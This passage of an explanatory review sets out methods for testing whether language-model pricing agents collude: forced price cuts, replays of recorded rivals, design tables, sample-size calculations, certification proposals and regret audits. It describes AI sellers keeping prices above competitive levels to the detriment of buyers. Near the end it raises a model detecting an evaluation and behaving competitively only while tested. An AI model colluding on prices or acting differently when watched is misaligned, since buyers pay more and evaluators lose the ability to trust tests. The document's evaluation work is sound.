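| Warning | 1.58 | 0.24 | 1.45 | −0.04 |
| Deductions | 1.51 | 0.08 | 1.43 | −0.09 |
| Random third seller | 1.33 | −0.37 | 1.29 | −0.57 |

The deductions grew with the chance of detection, which depended mostly on average prices over the last 25 rounds. They also grew with a running total of each seller's overcharges, in which older overcharges counted less. Under Garra's formula, two sellers who steadily charged 1.73 would face a detection chance of about 0.32 and lose about 17 per cent of their profit. Each would keep roughly 26 a round in Garra's units, more than the 22 it would earn at the competitive price. Prices nevertheless fell almost to the competitive level, so a penalty may disrupt coordination even when coordinating still earns more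 than competing.

The third seller's effect is smaller than the last row suggests. Adding that seller narrows the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices from 0.45 to 0.17, so an index of −0.37 means a price only about 0.06 below the competitive one. The ranking of the other two measures is also uncertain. Garra tested whether the two wordings still led to different prices under each measure, but did not compare the measures with each other or with the runs with no measure. The study used only one model and one market, so the effects may not hold for others.

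Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran a larger test, with 90 runs per condition in the two-product market. A written prohibition on collusion brought no reliable improvement. Published rules with enforced sanctions lowered the average grade for market division from 3.1 to 1.8 and the share of severe cases from 50 to 5.6 per cent. Enforcement therefore worked better than a written prohibition in a group of markets that included separately trained models. But the sanctions were based on market outcomes much like those used for grading, so the sellers may have learned to avoid the signs of market division without lowering prices.

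## Which conditions an evaluator should vary

Testing every combination of twelve conditions at three levels each would require an evaluator to run 531,441 different markets. Bichler and colleagues say that testing every combination is infeasible even for their narrower set of deployment choices. The table lists the conditions most worth varying, based on earlier results. Some of the expected directions come from experiments with people and others from a single model, so opposite results are quite possible.

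| Condition | Levels | Reason to vary it | Expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of sellers, ordinary payoffs | 2, 3, 4 | People coordinate less in larger price markets | Price falls |
| Number of sellers, fixed incentives | 2, 3, 4 | The number had no effect in the adjusted markets of Hanaki and Masiliūnas | No change if incentives explain the fall |
| Composition | Four copies; three and one; two and two; all different | Lee found large differences between models | Depends on the models |
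| Cost or quality | Equal; one seller with a cost of 0.80 | Unequal people usually coordinate less | Index falls |
| Patience | Discount factor of 0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.95 | Two sellers need 0.39 to sustain the monopoly price | Price rises, mostly between 0.3 and 0.6 |
| Rivals' prices | Shown at once; 5 or 20 rounds late; with random errors; hidden | A seller can punish only the cuts it notices | Price falls with delay, errors or hiding |
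| Rivals' profits | Hidden; shown | People who saw them competed harder in quantity markets | Price falls |
| History | 5, 20 or 100 rounds; a summary | Summaries lowered Gemini's prices, but short histories did not | Price falls only with the summary |
| Output format | One price; a choice from a list; probabilities | The format made little difference by itself | No change |
| Wording of the goal | At least two versions | One sentence took DeepSeek-V3.1 below the competitive price | Unclear |
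| Opening price and allowed range | Free or fixed opening; range up to 5 or 10 | Gemini and Claude always open at the same prices | Final price follows the opening if sellers simply stop adjusting |
| Number of rounds | 200; 1,000, reported in stages | People needed 50 to 100 rounds to turn towards high prices | Late rise with two sellers, none with four |
| Replacement midway | None; the same model with no record; another model | Q-learning programs coordinated only with familiar partners | Price falls, then recovers |
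| Description of the task | A market; neutral labels with the same payoffs | Models have read about oligopoly | Index falls if recall explains it |

An evaluator can use the patience threshold to choose which discount factors and delays to test. Like slower decisions, a delay of k rounds before rivals see a price cut raises the threshold for two sellers from 0.39 to 0.39^(1/k). The threshold is 0.83 for a delay of five rounds and slightly more than 0.95 for a delay of 20, so a seller with a discount factor of 0.95 could sustain the monopoly price with the shorter delay but not with the longer one. Demand also has to vary at random in this test, because otherwise sellers can detect a rival's price cut from their own sales.

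### Changing the number of sellers and nothing else

Hanaki and Masiliūnas kept the benchmarks and incentives constant in a quantity market. An evaluator can do the same in a price market by dividing the buyers into groups, one for each pair of sellers, and letting each group buy only from its two sellers or not at all. Four sellers make six pairs, so each seller competes in three groups, each a third the size of the two-seller market. The competitive price is then 1.47, the monopoly price 1.92 and the patience threshold 0.39 for any number of sellers. Adding sellers still means that more of them have to keep to a high price, and that retaliation by a single rival lowers a seller's profit less. If prices fall with ordinary payoffs but not when buyers are divided this way, the incentives explain the fall.

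Riemer and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, made a simpler adjustment. In a three-seller market, they raised the product quality to 3 and the differentiation parameter μ to 0.315, intending to keep the competitive and monopoly prices about the same as with two sellers. The competitive price stays at 1.47. But if the appeal of buying nothing keeps its usual value of 0, the monopoly price rises to about 2.85, because buyers who value the product more are less likely to stop buying it as the price goes up.

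### Recomputing the benchmarks

Errors of this kind are easy to avoid, because both benchmarks of the logit market satisfy short equations. At the competitive benchmark, each seller's price is

p_i = c_i + μ/(1 − q_i),

where c_i is its cost and q_i its share of buyers. At the monopoly benchmark, it is

p_i = c_i + μ/q₀,

where q₀ is the share of buyers who buy nothing. The shares depend on the prices, so the evaluator starts from a guess, computes the shares, moves each price part of the way towards the value the equation gives, and repeats until the prices stop changing.

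Suppose one of two sellers has a cost of 0.80 and the other a cost of 1. The competitive prices are then 1.35 and 1.42, and the monopoly prices are 1.81 and 2.01. If an evaluator used the equal-cost benchmarks, a pair charging the competitive prices would have a price index of −0.19 and would look as if it were in a price war.

### Forcing a price cut

High prices can result from a threat of retaliation or from sellers' similar habits. Tran and Yu's forced price cut is the most direct way to distinguish these causes. It makes one seller undercut for a single round and compares that market with an identical one without the cut.

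In Tran and Yu's example, both sellers charge 1.81 and then one cuts its price to 1.63. The table shows the profit from this cut over two rounds in the logit market if the first seller then returns to 1.81, with the second round weighted by 0.95.

| Rival's response | Rival's price in the next round | Effect of the cut on profit |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the cut | 1.81 | +0.039 |
| Follows 40 per cent of it | 1.74 | +0.002 |
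| Matches it | 1.63 | −0.054 |

The middle row shows how a rival would respond to the price cut if it cared only about current profit. A response of that size removes almost the whole gain from the cut without any intention to punish, and would make the cut unprofitable if it lasted a second round. The evaluator therefore needs to show both that the rival responded more strongly than a seller maximising current profit would and that the cut lost money.

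The evaluator should force price cuts of several sizes, because a rival may not respond to small ones. Copies of one small model that Tran and Yu trained could profit from cuts of up to 5 per cent against it, but its responses made cuts of 20 per cent unprofitable. It is also worth forcing a cut that lasts for many rounds, since Q-learning programs that deterred a one-round cut remained vulnerable to longer plans. Forcing a price increase would show whether the rival reacts to any price change or only to cuts.

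Two copies of a market can also diverge by chance. Tran and Yu gave their copies the same random seeds and checked how often the models' choices agreed when neither copy had a forced cut. Models they ran on their own machines agreed in 94 to 98 per cent of calls, while OpenAI's models, which they accessed over the internet, agreed in 23 to 45 per cent. An evaluator of commercial models will therefore need many more forced cuts, plus pairs of copies without forced cuts to measure the chance variation.

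The test should include a seller that is known to punish rivals' price cuts. When Tran and Yu told Qwen3-8B to hold the monopoly price and respond to price cuts, it lowered its price by 1.72 times a rival's cut. If a test cannot detect punishment by a seller with such instructions, its failure to find punishment by other sellers is weak evidence that they don't punish.

### Replacing the rival with a recording

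A second check replaces the live rivals with prices recorded in an earlier run. The program still calculates sales from the seller's price and the recorded ones, but the recorded prices don't respond to the seller's. The recording has to come from a run other than the seller's own. Otherwise, a seller that makes the same choices again will see exactly what it saw before, and the evaluator will learn nothing.

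A seller that keeps its price high because it expects retaliation should eventually learn that a recording of a rival's prices does not retaliate. If the recorded price is always 1.80, the most profitable reply is about 1.61, which earns 0.36 a round instead of 0.33. A seller that charges 1.80 from habit will stay there, but so will one that expects a live rival to retaliate and never experiments. This check therefore works best alongside a forced price cut.

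Random prices make a useful third case. If a seller charges about the same against a live rival, a recording and random prices, its price depends little on what its rivals do. Tran and Yu found an extreme example in a trading market, where a small model trained against copies of itself traded the same way when it had no rival.

### First rounds, newcomers and neutral labels

First-round choices show what sellers share before they have seen each other, and the coordination index for matching games can measure this. In Lee's data the index is 1 among copies of Gemini, 1 among copies of Claude and 0 between the two models, because each model always opened at its own fixed price. Doubling the allowed range would show whether Claude's opening price moves to the new midpoint. Markets that combined the two models had the highest collusion index, so sellers do not need to open at the same price to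 end at a profitable one. Riemer and colleagues controlled the starting point by giving each seller an invented first round with prices within 0.05 of the competitive price. Two copies of a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model still averaged a price of 1.67 over the next 300 rounds.

Replacing a seller midway tests whether coordination depends on the sellers' shared history. The newcomer can be a copy of the same model that either reads the last 20 rounds of prices or starts with an empty record. If it matches the current price only when it can read the record, past prices are enough for it to coordinate, and a real shop that switched AI vendors could join a high-price market just as quickly. If it also matches the price with an empty record, the likelier cause is a tendency the model already had.

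An evaluator can test whether a model is recalling what textbooks teach about oligopoly by keeping the payoffs the same and removing all references to a market. Hanaki and Masiliūnas used neutral instructions and relabelled choices, which could also work for language models as long as half of the runs reverse the scale and no important outcome falls on a prominent number.

Removing the market description may also make the task harder. When Riemer and colleagues presented the pricing problem as symbolic mathematics, the average price rose to 2.83 and the collusion index fell to −1.31. The model also priced worse without a rival in the symbolic version, so the index fell because the model had become a poor optimiser, and the fall is not evidence of recall. The comparison is informative only for a model that can find the best price without a rival under both descriptions.

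### Thirty-five compositions

Four models can fill four seats in 35 different combinations if the order of the seats does not matter. Lee ran 11 of them.

| Pattern | Possible compositions | Run by Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Four copies of one model | 4 | 4 |
| Three of one, one of another | 12 | 0 |
| Two of one, two of another | 6 | 6 |
| Two of one, one each of two others | 12 | 0 |
| One of each | 1 | 1 |

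The number grows quickly with the choice of models. With ten models there would be 715 compositions.

The three-to-one markets would show whether a single different seller can break coordination. If one DeepSeek seller among three Claude sellers lowers the index from 0.79 to about 0.33, the level with two of each, one seller that keeps undercutting is enough. If the index stays near 0.79, three sellers can keep coordinating despite a rival that prices below them, as price leaders do with a competitive fringe. A market with one Gemini seller and three DeepSeek sellers would test the reverse, whether a single seller can hold the price up.

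Three compositions leave out GPT-5 nano and have two copies of one model and one copy each of two others. Testing them would help show whether GPT-5 nano alone causes the low index in the fully mixed market.

### How many runs

To compare the share of collusive runs across conditions, an evaluator has to decide in advance what counts as collusive. Lee used a collusion index of at least 0.6, with separate categories for runs whose price was far above the monopoly level or below cost. Categories are useful because an average of two kinds of outcome can fall at a value typical of neither.

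For a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level with 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, the number of runs needed in each condition is

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)².

Here p₁ is 0.5, p₂ is 0.2 and p̄, their average, is 0.35. The terms in the square bracket come to about 1.32 and 0.54, so n is 1.86²/0.09, or about 39. Fisher's exact test, which is more conservative with small samples, would need about 45. The chance of detecting the difference is only about one in two with the 20 runs that Lee used, and a little over one in four with the ten that Keppo and colleagues used.

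Longer runs do not substitute for more runs. Lee divided rounds 51 to 200 of each run into three stretches of 50 and found that the collusion index was highly correlated between stretches (0.75 to 0.99). At a correlation of 0.9, three stretches from one run provide about as much information as 1.07 independent runs.

Comparing average indices may take fewer or more runs than counting collusive runs, depending on the market. Lee's confidence intervals imply that the index's standard deviation across runs was about 0.2 for four Claude sellers and 0.65 for the fully mixed market. To detect a drop of 0.3, an evaluator would need fewer than ten runs per condition in the first market and about 74 in the second.

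### A smaller design in stages

Running all 35 compositions 39 times each, for 200 rounds, would take about 1.1 million model calls, even with every other condition held fixed. An evaluator can answer the main questions with about a quarter as many calls by using a staged design.

| Stage | Markets | Runs | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Competence | Each of the four models as the only seller, for 100 rounds | 20 | 2,000 |
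| 2. Screening | Four Claude sellers, four Gemini sellers, and the six markets in which another model takes one of the seats | 160 | 128,000 |
| 3. Confirmation | The mixture with the largest effect and its single-model market, 40 new runs each | 80 | 64,000 |
| 4. Settings | Five settings with two levels each, in 16 balanced combinations | 80 | 64,000 |
| 5. Forced cuts | 40 settled runs, each copied four times for ten rounds: three sizes of cut and no cut | 160 copies | 6,400 |

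The first stage removes models that cannot price at all. For example, Garra rejected DeepSeek-V3 because it failed when it had no competitor, and used DeepSeek-V3.1 instead. The second stage starts from Claude and Gemini because coordination can break down only in a market that already coordinates. Four Claude sellers colluded in 85 per cent of runs. With 20 runs per composition, this stage can detect a fall from that rate to about 40 per cent, but it will often miss smaller falls. The third stage needs new runs because the largest of six observed effects probably overstates the true effect.

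In the fourth stage, the evaluator changes several settings at once. There could be five: composition, visible or hidden prices, full history or summary, the wording of the goal, and the allowed price range. If the evaluator runs 16 of the 32 possible combinations five times each, and chooses them so that the settings are balanced against each other, every setting has 40 runs at each of its two levels. This takes 80 runs, whereas testing each setting separately against a shared baseline would take 240. However, each comparison averages over the other settings, so an effect that appears only when prices are hidden, for example, would look half as large as it is.

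In every stage, the evaluator should interleave runs of the different conditions and, as Lee did, assign models to seats at random. Otherwise a developer's overnight update to a model could look like an effect of the last condition tested.

Money is less of an obstacle than one might expect from the number of calls. At the list prices that Lee gives, and with prompts of around 900 tokens, the original 176,000 decisions would cost about $100, and the staged design would cost a few hundred dollars. Garra's series of experiments with DeepSeek-V3.1 also cost about $100. With models that reason at length, the replies in the staged design would cost about $13,000 if each ran to 5,000 tokens at $10 per million. Time can also be a limit. Keppo and colleagues needed 1,184 hours on their own machines for their 30 runs with three to five sellers. At that rate, 40 runs of one such condition would take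 more than two months if they ran one after another.

### Certifying pricing agents

Riemer and colleagues argue that regulators should assume that agents with written reasoning will collude, and that a firm should have to show otherwise through tests like these before using one to set prices. To be certified, an agent would have to pass private tests that change often, so that developers cannot train for them. It would be judged by its prices and profits and paired with varied counterparts, including copies of itself and programs known to collude or compete. The certificate would apply to one fixed set of instructions, and any later change to the instructions or the model would void it.

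Riemer and colleagues base their case for judging behaviour on an experiment in which they altered a model's internal activity while it reasoned. The collusion index ranged from 0.01 to 0.78 depending on the strength of the change. Another model read the reasoning and estimated the probability of collusion at between 32 and 34 per cent throughout. Six further models did no better as judges. Instructions were also an unreliable guide. Telling the sellers to avoid collusion lowered the index from 0.44 to 0.19 but raised the average price from 1.67 to 1.90. A certificate based on profit alone would have favoured this change even though it made buyers worse off, so Riemer and colleagues also require prices near the competitive level.

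Lee's results support the demand for varied counterparts. DeepSeek earned far more of the monopoly profit alongside Gemini than among copies of itself, so a test in self-play would have missed most of the problem. But a certifier can test an agent in only a few of the markets it will enter. *The Market Is the Reward* (2026) objects that an agent's behaviour depends on the rules and the other participants, and reports a simulation in which the same agents gained or lost depending on the market rule. It regards certification as a complement to better market rules and notes that the first live marketplaces for agents combine the two. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) also treats certificates as one layer of protection. It proposes that agents be certified, mainly for robustness against attack, before they enter a market, and that they be retested periodically.

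Requiring a new certificate after every change of instructions would be expensive for firms, but a certificate covering several sets of instructions might not be valid for all of them. Bichler and colleagues found that changing the settings alone greatly changed the prices their model set, so they conclude that auditors must examine more than the model and its prompt.

Critics also doubt that simulated markets resemble real ones. Riemer and colleagues reply that simple markets probably make collusion harder, because real ones have stable competitors and predictable demand. That reply is weak for most of the tests described here, because their competitors and demand never change and sellers usually see every price exactly.

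A harder problem is that a model may detect a test and compete only while it lasts, just as Volkswagen's diesel cars limited their emissions only during tests. Riemer and colleagues doubt that a model's written reasoning would reveal this. They suggest examining its internal activity for signs that it is treating the situation as a test, but buyers of commercial models do not have access to that activity.

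### Auditing sellers from their own records

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, avoid that problem by checking what a seller did in the real market. They doubt that laboratory tests can cover more than a small part of the situations a pricing program will meet. Their audit measures calibrated regret, also known as swap regret. For each price the seller charged, the auditor calculates how much more the seller would have earned by charging one other price in every round where it used that price, with rivals' prices unchanged. A competitive seller's regret should shrink towards zero as it learns.

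If two sellers in the logit market both charge 1.80, each could have earned about 0.037 more a round by charging 1.61, so both fail the audit. If both charge the competitive price of 1.47, neither could have earned more, so both pass. The audit ignores any retaliation that a price cut would have provoked, so a seller that keeps its price high for fear of a price war also fails. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* points out that such an audit catches both sellers that have learned to retaliate and sellers that price badly by mistake. An authority could therefore act without first settling why the price is high. The audit needs only one seller's records, and a seller can pass whatever its rivals do.

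A test that checks only whether a single fixed price would have earned more can miss a more profitable pricing strategy. In an example by Hartline and colleagues, a seller can identify buyers who place a low value on the product. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same high price as its rival. No single price would have earned more, so the seller passes this test. Calibrated regret is calculated separately for each of the two prices, and it shows that 0.60 would have earned more than 0.66.

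The auditor must estimate what would have happened at prices the seller rarely charged. The 2024 method requires the seller to charge every price occasionally and to record the probability of each. If the seller charges 1.61 in one round out of 50, each of those rounds counts 50 times in the estimate. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) drops the requirement to try every price and assumes that untested prices would have had the outcome most damaging to the seller that its data allow.

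Language models that stop changing their prices, as many of Lee's Gemini and Claude sellers did, could fail under this rule even when they are competing. A seller that always charges 1.47 has no evidence that another price would have earned less. To pass, firms would have to make their models try other prices.

The other weak point is that the authority may know only a range for a seller's cost, and the seller passes if its prices make sense for at least one cost in that range. For example, a seller with a cost of 1.38 earns the most by charging 1.80 when its rival charges 1.80. If the seller's true cost is 1 but the authority accepts that it could be 1.38, the seller passes at a price close to the monopoly level. Hartline and colleagues found the same problem in simulations with Q-learning sellers, which failed when the auditor knew their cost precisely and passed when the auditor's range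 extended far above the true cost. They suggest that authorities investigate which costs are reasonable in each market.
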